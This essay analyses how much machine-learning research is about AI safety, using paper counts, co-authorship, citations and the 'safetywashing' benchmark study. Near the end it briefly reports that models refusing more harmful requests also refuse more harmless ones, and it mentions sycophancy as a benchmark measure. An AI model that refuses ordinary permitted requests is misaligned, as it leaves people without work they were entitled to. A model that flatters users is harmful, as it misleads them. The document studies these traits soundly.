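*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes how the AI Safety Research Tracker checked about 2,300 safety papers for ties to the dedicated safety community. The tracker searched each paper's opening page and acknowledgements for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed tie.

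| Year | Safety papers checked | With a tie | Without a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 (56%) | 4 |
| 2020–2025 | about 1,320 | about 445 (34%) | about 875 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 954 | 150 (16%) | 804 |

The middle row is estimated by subtracting the other two from the rounded totals. It is still a better baseline than 2019, which had so few papers that the 95% confidence interval for the 56% figure runs from 21% to 86%. The fall from about a third to a sixth is much harder to attribute to chance.

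Safety papers from the dedicated community also grew as a share of all accepted papers, but by far less than safety papers from other authors. Those with a tie to the community rose from 0.2% in 2019 to about 1.3% in 2026, while those without one rose from 0.1% to about 7.0%. Both 2026 figures assume that the 45 safety papers with no available text resembled the rest.

The numbers of tied papers are lower bounds, because the search covered only the listed names and could miss a mentor thanked deep in an appendix. The Tracker's makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 figure from 150 to about 167. For the share to have stayed at a third, about 320 of that year's papers would need a tie, so the search would have had to miss more than half of them in 2026 and hardly any in earlier years.

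A bigger uncertainty is who belongs on the list. A doctoral student who discovered the subject in a reading group on existential risk but now works at an unlisted university counts as an outsider. The list also includes Google DeepMind and Mila, a large academic institute in Montreal, so many people who do ordinary machine learning research count as insiders.

The Tracker at least began with every accepted paper. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* was compiled mainly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by following references from review articles. A list made that way tends to miss papers by outsiders, which would make the dedicated community look more dominant than it is.

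### Fellowships, companies and one large donor

The Tracker's makers also tried to identify which organisation led each paper. MATS, a fellowship programme in which experienced researchers mentor people new to AI safety, comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The ranking favours fellowships and institutes over companies. MATS gets credit even if it appears only in the acknowledgements, and Mila gets credit for some papers its members only co-wrote or mentored, but a company gets credit only if its own staff led the work.

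Companies do better in a count of papers with at least one author from the company. Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Together they have at most 232, about a tenth of the safety papers, because a paper with authors from two of these companies is counted twice. The three best-known AI companies therefore can't account for much of the growth directly.

Open Philanthropy, which also sponsored the 2016 NIPS workshop, is the philanthropic funder that authors credit most often. They name it in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 papers are a fifth of the papers with a tie but only about 5% of all the safety papers. Open Philanthropy probably supported more than 120, since a grant to a fellowship or a university group can pay for research whose authors never mention the donor.

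### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship could show how closely safety researchers are connected to the rest of machine learning, but Roytburg and Miller studied only papers on safety and ethics. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

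In this network, safety and ethics authors clearly preferred to link within their own group. Same-group links made up 83.1% of the total. Random pairing would have given about 51% (0.55² + 0.45²), since safety authors held about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors 45%.

The size of the gap is less certain because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report separate rates of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, which fit the overall 83.1% only if the calculation has no separate category for these mixed authors. It seems to have either left them out or assigned each to one field. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields.

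Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors provided 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% provided 88.1%. In their abstract, they write that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the bridging connections, but their detailed results are for authors.

They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still provided 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% provided 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the few prolific people who connect almost any network of co-authors, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

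The divide looks milder by another of their measures. Chains of at most five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected this way, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for the same divide in the text of papers. They had a language model score how much each of some 3,500 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and it classed 95.4% as "disengagement". They define this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the category also includes papers that never mention the other field, even when there is no particular reason to do so, such as a paper on faster red-teaming that doesn't discuss biased hiring.

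Neither study measures how separate safety is from the rest of machine learning, because both collections contain only safety and ethics papers. Someone with two safety papers and thirty on image generation looks the same in the network as a full-time safety researcher.

Where safety papers are published doesn't show whether they come from the mainstream either. Of the safety papers Silva and Oduro examined, 97.1% appeared outside the three ethics conferences, nearly the same share as for all the papers in their study (97.5%).

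In Roytburg and Miller's full collection, 16,126 of the 20,690 authors (78%) appear on only one paper. This is a hint of mainstream involvement, because many of them may be ordinary machine learning researchers who wrote about safety or ethics once. But others will be students with a single publication so far, and any fast-growing field has many newcomers.

A better test would be to search earlier proceedings for the people who wrote the Tracker's 2026 safety papers. If most of them had previously published on other subjects at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, established researchers would have moved towards safety. If most had never published there, newcomers would account for more of the growth. The names and titles are public, so the main difficulty would be telling apart people who share a name.

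### A sudden reversal between China and the United States

The AI Index counts papers by authors' country for its broader category of responsible AI. In 2024 the United States had 788 papers and China 322. In 2025 China had 812 and the United States 394, followed by Singapore with 112, the United Kingdom with 103 and Hong Kong with 98. The United States still leads for 2019–2025 as a whole. A paper with authors in several countries appears to count once for each, since the ten highest country totals add up to more than the 1,521 papers published.

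If the counts are taken at face value, all of the net growth in 2025 came from China, which gained 490 papers while the total rose by 243. Spending by a few American and British donors would not easily explain that.

However, the American total fell by exactly half in a year when the number of responsible AI papers grew by 19%. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. A long-standing lead doesn't explain such a sudden swing, and a change in how the AI Index assigned papers to countries could have produced some of it. Chinese institutions appeared on 53% of responsible AI papers in 2025, but this suggests a particular interest in the subject only if they appeared on a smaller share of all accepted papers.

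ETO's figures for 2018–2023 look quite different. American authors contributed to 30% of its safety articles, European authors to 18% and Chinese authors to 12%. Chinese authors were less prominent in safety than in AI research overall. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, which may lower China's share, and its data end before the reversal.

Research closer to the narrow definition of safety was already growing in China by then. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month, on average, over the previous six months, on subjects such as the misuse of AI in biology and "power-seeking" in language models. Eleven research groups wrote many of them, so China may have its own small community of specialists. A rise in Chinese papers wouldn't necessarily mean the subject had spread to ordinary researchers there.

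### Safety's share of what companies publish

Company and university researchers seldom write papers together. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the number of AI preprints with both kinds of author was usually between 0.23 and 0.37 times the number expected if authors teamed up at random. Companies might therefore have quite different priorities from universities.

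On the best available comparison, companies devote a slightly larger share of their papers to safety than universities do. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of generative AI papers at the companies they studied and 12% at the universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The universities still produced about twice as many safety and reliability papers, 795 against 383 before this adjustment. The percentages aren't comparable with the Tracker's 8.3%, because they include reliability as well as safety and cover only generative AI.

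*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Lennart Finke, 2026) estimates how the share of research about safety changed over time at three companies. Finke gave a language model the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and asked how likely each was to be about safety. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

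Anthropic's decline may not be real. In the online discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a reader pointed out that Finke hadn't included Anthropic's alignment blog, where it posts much of its safety research. Finke agreed to add the blog in a later version. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share.

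The same reader objected, more basically, that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 10 of them about safety. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the other 90, safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research. A company that becomes more secretive about its best methods will therefore appear to care more about safety. This may already be happening, since Strauss and colleagues saw signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind.

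Even a correct share would not separate public benefit from commercial benefit. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 31 of the 80 papers were about making better use of human feedback in training. According to the study, much of that work makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company. Companies probably have weaker incentives to research how several AI systems interact, according to the same analysis, and the study found no company papers on that subject.

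### New authors and their reasons

The Tracker's results support the claim that safety has become a normal subject for machine learning researchers. People outside the dedicated organisations now write most of the papers, and reviewers accept them. A few donors are therefore unlikely to have funded most of the growth, though they may have helped to start it by paying for early work that others took up.

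A subject can also spread because it is useful. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique. It uses people's preferences between answers to guide a model's training. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that preprints on the technique rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to its adoption as standard practice. Almost all the researchers who wrote these preprints could have taken up the subject without any fear of catastrophe.

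The Tracker's makers suggest that because so many papers now come from outside the community, its supporters should focus on improving the work of researchers already interested in safety. But even a paper's funding is an imperfect guide to why its author works on safety. A student may accept a safety grant because it is the only one on offer, while a professor who worries about loss of control may have a government grant for "trustworthy AI".

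## What do citations add to paper counts?

Safety articles get more citations than AI articles in general, and a few famous papers don't account for the difference. A paper count gives every paper equal weight, so citations add information about which papers other researchers use. They are weaker evidence of motive, because a researcher may cite a paper on catastrophic failures out of concern about them or only to show that a new method outperforms the one in that paper.

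### Safety's share of citations

According to ETO, which defines safety broadly, the average safety article from 2018–2023 has 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Safety makes up about 2% of AI articles, so it gets about 2% × 28/16 = 3.5% of the citations.

Newer tables in ETO's Research Almanac give averages for 2019–2024 by the authors' country. The last two rows below show these averages divided by the matching ETO figures for all AI research.

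| Authors | Safety's share of AI articles | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Safety's share of AI citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2018–2023 | about 2% | 28 | 16 | about 3.5% |
| United States, 2019–2024 | 4.5% | 48.1 | 33.9 | 6.4% |
| China, 2019–2024 | 1.5% | 35.5 | 22.3 | 2.3% |

Nine countries appear in both sets of tables, and safety articles average more citations in all nine. But the lead ranges from 11% in the United Kingdom to 94% in Japan, and only Japan's exceeds the worldwide lead of 75%. Part of the worldwide lead therefore probably comes from the mix of countries among safety authors. American authors, whose AI articles get more citations than most, contribute to 21% of safety articles but only 14% of all AI articles. Indian authors, whose articles get few citations, contribute to 4% of safety articles and 10% of all AI articles.

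The same tables imply that about 56,000 of 1.85 million articles, or 3%, were about safety. If safety articles still had 1.75 times the average number of citations, their share of citations would be about 5%. ETO revised its database between editions, which may account for some of the increase from 2% to 3%.

Mistakes by ETO's classifier affect these estimates too. If half of the articles it marked as safety were ordinary AI articles with 16 citations each, the real safety articles would average 40, given the overall average of 28. They would make up 1% of AI articles and get 2.5% of the citations. Their lead in citations per article would be larger than estimated, and their share of all citations would be smaller.

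### One famous paper can double an average

If 99 papers have 10 citations each and one has 1,010, the mean is 20, twice the count for each of the 99. If that one paper also had 10, the mean would be 10. The median, the middle value when the papers are ranked by citations, is 10 in both cases.

Citations at real conferences are even more unequal than this. In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected citation counts for 60,406 papers from seven conferences between 2014 and 2024. ICLR papers had a mean of 230 citations and a median of 35. They also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper has them all. It was between 0.6 and 0.8 across the conferences, compared with about 0.5 in the invented example.

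A few famous papers could therefore have produced the whole gap between 28 and 16. ETO's newer tables allow a rough test because they separately list the top-cited articles, the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. Of the 6,772 safety articles with Chinese authors, 916 are in this group, and they have about 65% of the citations. Without them, the average falls from 35.5 citations per article to 14.2. Removing the top-cited articles from all AI articles with Chinese authors leaves an average of 8.5. Safety articles then average about 1.7 times as many citations as AI articles overall, slightly more than the 1.6 times when the top-cited articles are included.

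The American figures are similar, at 17.9 citations per safety article and 10.5 per AI article, though the comparison is less even. The top-cited group contains 14% of American safety articles and 16% of American AI articles, so removing it excludes a larger share of the AI articles. In both countries, safety articles outside the top-cited group also receive more citations than AI articles outside it.

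Comparing averages can even give the opposite result from comparing typical papers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 benchmarks for the safety of language models with 382 other papers on the same subjects, using five measures of uptake, including citations per day. The other papers had higher averages on most of the measures, but the benchmarks tended to rank higher on all five. The difference in ranks was statistically significant only for the two measures based on GitHub stars, a kind of bookmark for software.

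### Why growing topics gain citations

Papers on a fast-growing topic tend to get more citations because there are more later papers to cite them. Suppose every paper cites ten papers on the same topic from the year before. If 100 papers appear each year, they make 1,000 citations, or 10 for each of the previous year's papers. If the number then doubles to 200, the new papers make 2,000 citations, and each of the 100 earlier papers gets 20, even though it is no better or more highly regarded.

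Growth also pulls down the average number of citations per paper, because it makes the average paper younger. At the end of the second year, the 200 new papers in the example have no citations yet. The average over both years is 2,000/300, or 6.7, compared with 5 for the topic that didn't grow. The growing topic's average is now one-third higher instead of double, and the gap will widen again once the new papers have had time to collect citations.

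The age effect may explain why the average citation count for safety articles fell between two editions of ETO's figures. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave an average of 33 for articles from 2017–2022, and the next edition gave 28 for 2018–2023. The average for all AI articles was 16 in both editions. Output of safety articles jumped in 2023, and those articles had had little time to attract citations, so the fall isn't evidence that interest in safety declined.

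Researchers who study citations usually normalise for age by dividing each paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year, then averaging these ratios. A 2020 paper with 60 citations scores 2 if the average for its field and year is 30, and a 2023 paper with 12 citations scores 1.5 if the average is 8. A topic whose papers have an average score of 1 is cited at the average rate for its field.

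Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field and year removes the effect of age but only part of the effect of growth, and the result depends on the choice of field. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019–2024, and growth of 886% over that period. A paper on jailbreaks can pick up citations from any of them, so it may look exceptional among AI articles in general but ordinary among papers on language models. The second comparison is better for finding out whether safety attracts more interest than other research on the same systems. The field can also be too narrow, since safety papers compared only with each other will always average 1.

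One famous paper can still skew a normalised average. A more robust measure is the share of a topic's papers that are among the most cited 10% for their field and year. If safety papers are cited like other papers in the field, that share will be 10%.

No such figure exists for the narrow definition of safety. Silva and Oduro didn't look at citations, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the paper on the Tracker, leaves citation networks to future work. Collecting the citation counts looks feasible, since Ma and colleagues matched 99.3% of their papers to records in Semantic Scholar, a free database. Someone could do the same for the Tracker's 2,328 safety papers and compare each paper's citations with those of other papers from the same conference and year.

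### What a citation signals

Attack papers are especially likely to collect citations because anyone who proposes a defence has to show that it stops the known attacks, and so cites the same earlier papers. By early 2022, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had more than 6,000 citations, and Toner and Acharya describe it as the usual summary of early work on the subject. Researchers probably didn't need a view about how dangerous AI might become to make most of those citations. A theoretical paper on loss of control may have influenced many readers and still have few citations, because it offers no method for later researchers to try to beat.

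Researchers also sometimes cite a work for something other than its main subject. Toner and Acharya give the example of *Mind Children*, a 1988 book about the future of machine intelligence by the roboticist Hans Moravec. They think many authors cite it only for "Moravec's paradox", the observation that computers find abstract reasoning easy and walking hard. Using the book's citation count to measure interest in the long-term future of AI would wrongly include these citations.

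The author's reputation also seems to matter. Chu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between a benchmark's citation count and the highest h-index among its authors, where 1 would mean identical rankings. (A researcher with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) Code quality had no significant correlation with citations, though benchmarks with code that ran were cited more than those with no accessible code. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes.

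These results are imprecise because they cover only 31 benchmarks, and they don't show that people cite famous researchers regardless of merit. Prominent researchers may have better ideas, which can't be measured by how tidy their code is. But if reputation attracts citations, a few well-known people moving into safety could raise the average citation count of safety papers without any change in what other researchers care about.

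Who cites a paper also matters. By Ma and colleagues' count, about 46% of the citations to ICLR papers and 26% of those to NeurIPS papers come from papers at leading conferences. The rest come from journals, smaller conferences, preprints and other sources. To measure attention within mainstream machine learning, it would make more sense to count only citations from main-conference papers that aren't about safety. A safety paper popular only among safety researchers would then score close to zero.

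Roytburg and Miller did not use citations in their study of safety and ethics researchers. They considered citations a noisy signal of how people receive an idea, and preferred co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration. Co-authorship is a sensible measure of who works together, but it can't show influence between people who never meet. Citations also have a direction, so they can show whether general machine learning papers cite safety papers or only the reverse.

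### How researchers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) is a good test of what citations add because it is a preprint, which a count of conference papers leaves out. It sets out a research agenda instead of reporting a new result. An online review with the same title reports 3,661 Google Scholar citations. That figure dates from 2025 at the latest, so the current total is almost certainly higher.

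Early evidence is mixed on whether "Concrete Problems" turned worries about advanced AI into technical research. Toner and Acharya used a map that groups papers by their citation links and found eight clusters of technical safety research, none of which included "Concrete Problems". It was the second most cited work in another cluster of 1,268 publications about the future of AI, behind *The Singularity is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's popular book on machines overtaking human intelligence. Researchers in the technical clusters could still have cited the paper, but its closest links in 2022 seem to have been with general discussions of AI risk.

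Citations serve very different purposes. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a survey of the field's growth, first cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in a table, as one of eight general surveys. That citation shows little more than that the researchers knew the paper existed. They cite it again where they call preventing catastrophic mistakes during training a "non-negotiable need" for systems that act in the real world. This is the problem of safe exploration, one of five in the paper, which is how an agent can learn by trial and error without doing something disastrous. The second citation is evidence of concern about rare, severe failures, but most databases would record the two as one.

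Roytburg and Miller cite the paper as history. They connect the problems it describes with older disaster scenarios, such as an AI that pursues a trivial goal at humanity's expense, but do no technical work on them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) responds to the original paper's content. It calls the list of problems a "commonly cited taxonomy", matches each of three problems with a real case of an AI system causing harm, and looks for aspects of those cases that the original framework doesn't address. Although partly meant as criticism, it engages with the paper much more closely than a citation that only lists it in a table.

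No published study seems to have sorted the paper's thousands of citations by purpose. Reading the citing sentences in a random sample of 200 citing papers would estimate each purpose's share to within about seven percentage points. Papers that use one of the five problems to design their own experiments would be the best evidence that the agenda had changed what researchers do. If most of the citations were in opening sentences about the importance of safety, the total would mainly show that the paper had become a standard reference.

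## Can the growth be explained without concern about catastrophe?

Most of the growth can be explained without concern about catastrophe. About three-fifths of the growth in safety papers since 2020 comes from research on attacking language models, defending them or restricting what they do. Companies that sell chatbots need this work whether or not anyone fears a catastrophe. Interpretability accounts for roughly another third, and commercial need explains it less well. Concern about catastrophe may also have contributed earlier, by leading people to found AI companies or fund research that others then took up.

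### Five explanations

The share of accepted papers about safety nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, so a good explanation has to account for when the growth happened and which subjects grew.

| Explanation | What should have grown | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chat products have to refuse harmful requests | Red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards | Soon after ChatGPT |
| Researchers got cheap access to language models | Attacks and interpretability, along with other language-model research | Soon after ChatGPT |
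| Funders and regulators asked for safety work | Audits, dangerous-capability evaluations and governance | After new rules and grants |
| Authors relabelled familiar work as safety | Safety papers, at the expense of neighbouring subjects | Once the label became useful |
| Researchers became worried about catastrophe | Control, scheming, oversight and weapons risk | After prominent warnings |

Silva and Oduro favour the product explanation. They link the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the release of chat models.

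### From project to proceedings

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The deadline for ICLR 2023 had already passed, ICML's was two months away and NeurIPS's was in May. A research project usually takes several months, so few papers in the 2023 proceedings could have been responses to ChatGPT. The jump came in the 2024 proceedings, whose deadlines ran from September 2023 to May 2024 and left time for projects that began after ChatGPT's release.

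This timing fits both explanations equally well: products and cheap access, or worry about catastrophe. OpenAI began selling programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023, and in July Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download and examine. Also in March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in May the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A doctoral student who started a safety project that June could have been responding to OpenAI's release, the letter or the statement.

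Regulation probably didn't start the rise, though it may have helped to sustain it. The US executive order on AI (October 2023) and Britain's AI Safety Summit (November 2023) came after the ICLR 2024 deadline and too close to ICML's for most new projects. The Tracker's total for 2024 was 370 safety papers across the three conferences. If ICLR and ICML had stayed at the 2023 share of 1.5%, about 7% of NeurIPS papers would have had to be about safety to reach that total, but the Tracker's makers describe the three conferences' shares as similar. Government grants take even longer to lead to papers, and few of the papers list private donors as funders.

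### Which subjects grew

Silva and Oduro report how the mix of safety papers changed between 2020 and 2025. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of papers. Its second row combines red-teaming, robustness, alignment training, safeguards and most kinds of evaluation.

| Group | 2020 | 2025 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) | 32% |
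| Attack, defence and constraint | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) | 61% |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) | under 1% |
| Everything else | 3 (9%) | 90 (7%) | 7% |

Silva and Oduro warn that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 safety papers, and 2020 had only 34. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the change, because the 95% confidence interval for 19 papers out of 34 runs from about 39% to 71%, entirely above 32.5%.

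Interpretability's percentage fell only because research on attacks and constraints grew faster, from 0.1% of all accepted papers to 3.8%. The number of interpretability papers rose about 22-fold, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 2.1%.

The growth of that second group fits the product explanation well. The 28 papers on the four catastrophic subtopics make up only 2% of the group's 1,206 papers over the six years. The most frequent harm-related words in the safety abstracts include "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", which describe a chatbot giving a bad answer better than a system escaping human control. Agent foundations, the theoretical subject with the closest ties to older worries about superintelligence, hardly grew. People with those worries may have switched to experiments once capable models were available, so its slow growth is only weak evidence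 against concern.

The product explanation doesn't fit interpretability well, because a company can stop its chatbot giving bomb-making instructions without understanding how the model works internally. Ease of access explains the growth in interpretability papers better. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that interpretability research doesn't need the largest models and lends itself to publishable papers, which makes it attractive to universities. Researchers may also have written these papers out of curiosity, or because they worried about deceptive models.

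But cheap access made every kind of language-model research easier, so safety may have grown along with the rest. If a tenth of language-model papers were about safety every year, and language models went from 5% of a conference's papers to 60%, safety's share would rise from 0.5% to 6%. That is about as much as it really did, yet in this example researchers had not become more interested in safety relative to other questions about these models. The example's percentages are invented, and neither project reports safety's share of language-model papers. Anyone with the two datasets could calculate it, and a flat share would be strong evidence against a change in researchers' priorities.

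Another test is to compare the growth in papers on jailbreaks with the growth in papers on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. Hallucinations annoy customers every day but have little to do with loss of control, so if commercial need drove the growth, papers on both should have multiplied about as fast. Both projects put truthfulness in a separate class, so they already have most of the data needed for this. Strauss and colleagues list hallucinations among the significant gaps in research by companies and leading universities, along with copyright, persuasion and uses in healthcare and finance. Several of these could cost companies a lot of money, so commercial need hasn't drawn research evenly. They also find that company research is increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to bias in deployed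 models has declined.

### Why the Tracker shows a different order

The Tracker shows nearly the opposite early change. Adversarial robustness was its largest subtopic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and understanding already ranked first by a wide margin in 2020.

Different definitions of a safety paper probably explain most of the conflict. Silva and Oduro's rules exclude attacks on narrow vision models but include interpretability research on toy models, while the Tracker seems to include more of the older robustness papers. The Tracker's early figures also pool three years of papers from three conferences, while Silva and Oduro's cover one year at eight of their ten venues (the other two didn't meet in 2020). Both counts are small, with 105 papers in the Tracker's and 34 in Silva and Oduro's. Someone could settle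 the question in an afternoon by reading the Tracker's 105 abstracts and checking how Silva and Oduro labelled each paper.

The two sources do agree about what grew later. The Tracker includes 942 papers on alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards, but only 114 safety papers of any kind from before 2023. At least 828 of the 942 must therefore date from 2023 or later, as must at least 543 of its 657 interpretability papers. Both subjects surged on either count, but the claim that safety research moved from understanding models to attacking them depends on which count one uses.

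### Old work under a new name

The number of papers counted as safety can grow because the classifier's boundaries change or because authors describe their work differently. An author who once called a method "controllable text generation" might now call it "alignment". A language model that reads only titles and abstracts would then count the new paper as safety and the old one as general machine learning.

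One of Silva and Oduro's results fits this explanation. The steady gap between their screened and confirmed shares implies that safety was central enough for roughly a quarter of screened papers to pass the second stage in 2020, and about four-fifths in 2025. Silva and Oduro conclude that safety research became "more committed as it grew", but the same rise would appear if authors had learned that reviewers liked safety and moved it from the last line of the abstract to the first.

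If authors had only been relabelling their usual work as safety, other subjects should have shrunk as safety grew. Ethics, the subject closest to safety, stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, so few of the extra safety papers can have been relabelled ethics papers. Reliability is a likelier source, but the published results don't include its yearly share.

### The safetywashing study

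Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem in *Safetywashing*, a word they use for presenting improvements in a model's general capability as progress on safety. Several of them, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from people who take catastrophic risk seriously.

The researchers began with the scores of dozens of language models on 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and combined them into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differ most. Among the 26 chat models, that score captured about 71% of the variation across all 12 tests.

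For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rank the models in the same order and −1 if the rankings are reversed. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used to study oversight) | 0.89 |
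| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its restrictions | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the top four benchmarks are hard to distinguish from tests of capability. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, then announce the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability.

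A score's correlation with accuracy can depend more on the metric than on the subject being measured. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A measure of the calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

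Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability research gets labeled as safety research: work by safety teams or famous safety researchers is labeled that way by default, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want to please grant-makers. Default labeling and private safety grants should matter most within the dedicated safety community, which produced only a small part of the recent growth in conference papers.

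### What later studies found

A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' post summarising their study, pointed out that more capable models are usually newer and may have had more safety work done on them. A correlation could then result from that work and be weak evidence about the benchmark itself. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models and capability tests, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that better models won't solve by themselves. The version of *Safetywashing* in the NeurIPS proceedings accordingly advises safety researchers to prioritise measures that don't closely track a model's scale.

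A benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend heavily on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell dangerous behaviour by AI agents from harmless behaviour. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and the share of harmless cases it correctly identified was 0.85 across their first nine models but only 0.16 across 20. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, but individual correlations in their table could still shift with a different set of models.

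A larger test broadly supports them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. Refusal benchmarks were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

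*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in eight safety benchmarks. Describing how the models differed took three separate factors, which the paper calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. A model that a paper reports as "safer" may therefore be more knowledgeable, or may only refuse more often.

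### What safetywashing means for the counts

Ren and colleagues' finding about half of the benchmarks doesn't mean the same is true of half of the papers. A paper can use a capability-related benchmark to answer a real safety question, for instance by comparing two training methods on the same model.

Their results can still show which parts of the counts are most suspect. The high correlations were for scalable oversight, truthfulness, alignment with human preferences and older kinds of robustness test. Truthfulness has its own class in both counts, so it doesn't inflate the safety total. Alignment training and scalable oversight together make up 27% of the Tracker's safety papers and 23% of Silva and Oduro's. The suspect share is probably smaller than that, because alignment training can include methods that make a model refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous facts.

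Attacks on chatbots and defences against them had low or negative correlations with capability, and were among the subjects that grew most. Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards make up about a third of the papers in each count. Ren and colleagues didn't test interpretability. Safetywashing could thus have inflated the counts somewhat, but it doesn't explain the growth in jailbreak research well, because a more capable model doesn't automatically resist jailbreaks better.

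### Product work can reduce tail risk

A company may train its chatbot to refuse requests because it fears bad headlines, and the same training may stop somebody from getting help with a biological weapon. Users often get round the restrictions with the same trick in both cases. The correlation of −0.88 in Ren and colleagues' table also suggests that such defences become more valuable as models improve, since more capable models contain more knowledge that could help an attacker. A paper on jailbreaks can therefore reduce the risk of a catastrophe even if its authors never considered that risk.

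How much it reduces that risk is unclear, because the usual tests rarely measure severity or cover unforeseen risks, which matter most in rare disasters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 166 mainly report pass or fail rates, and 170 test only known risks specified in advance. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

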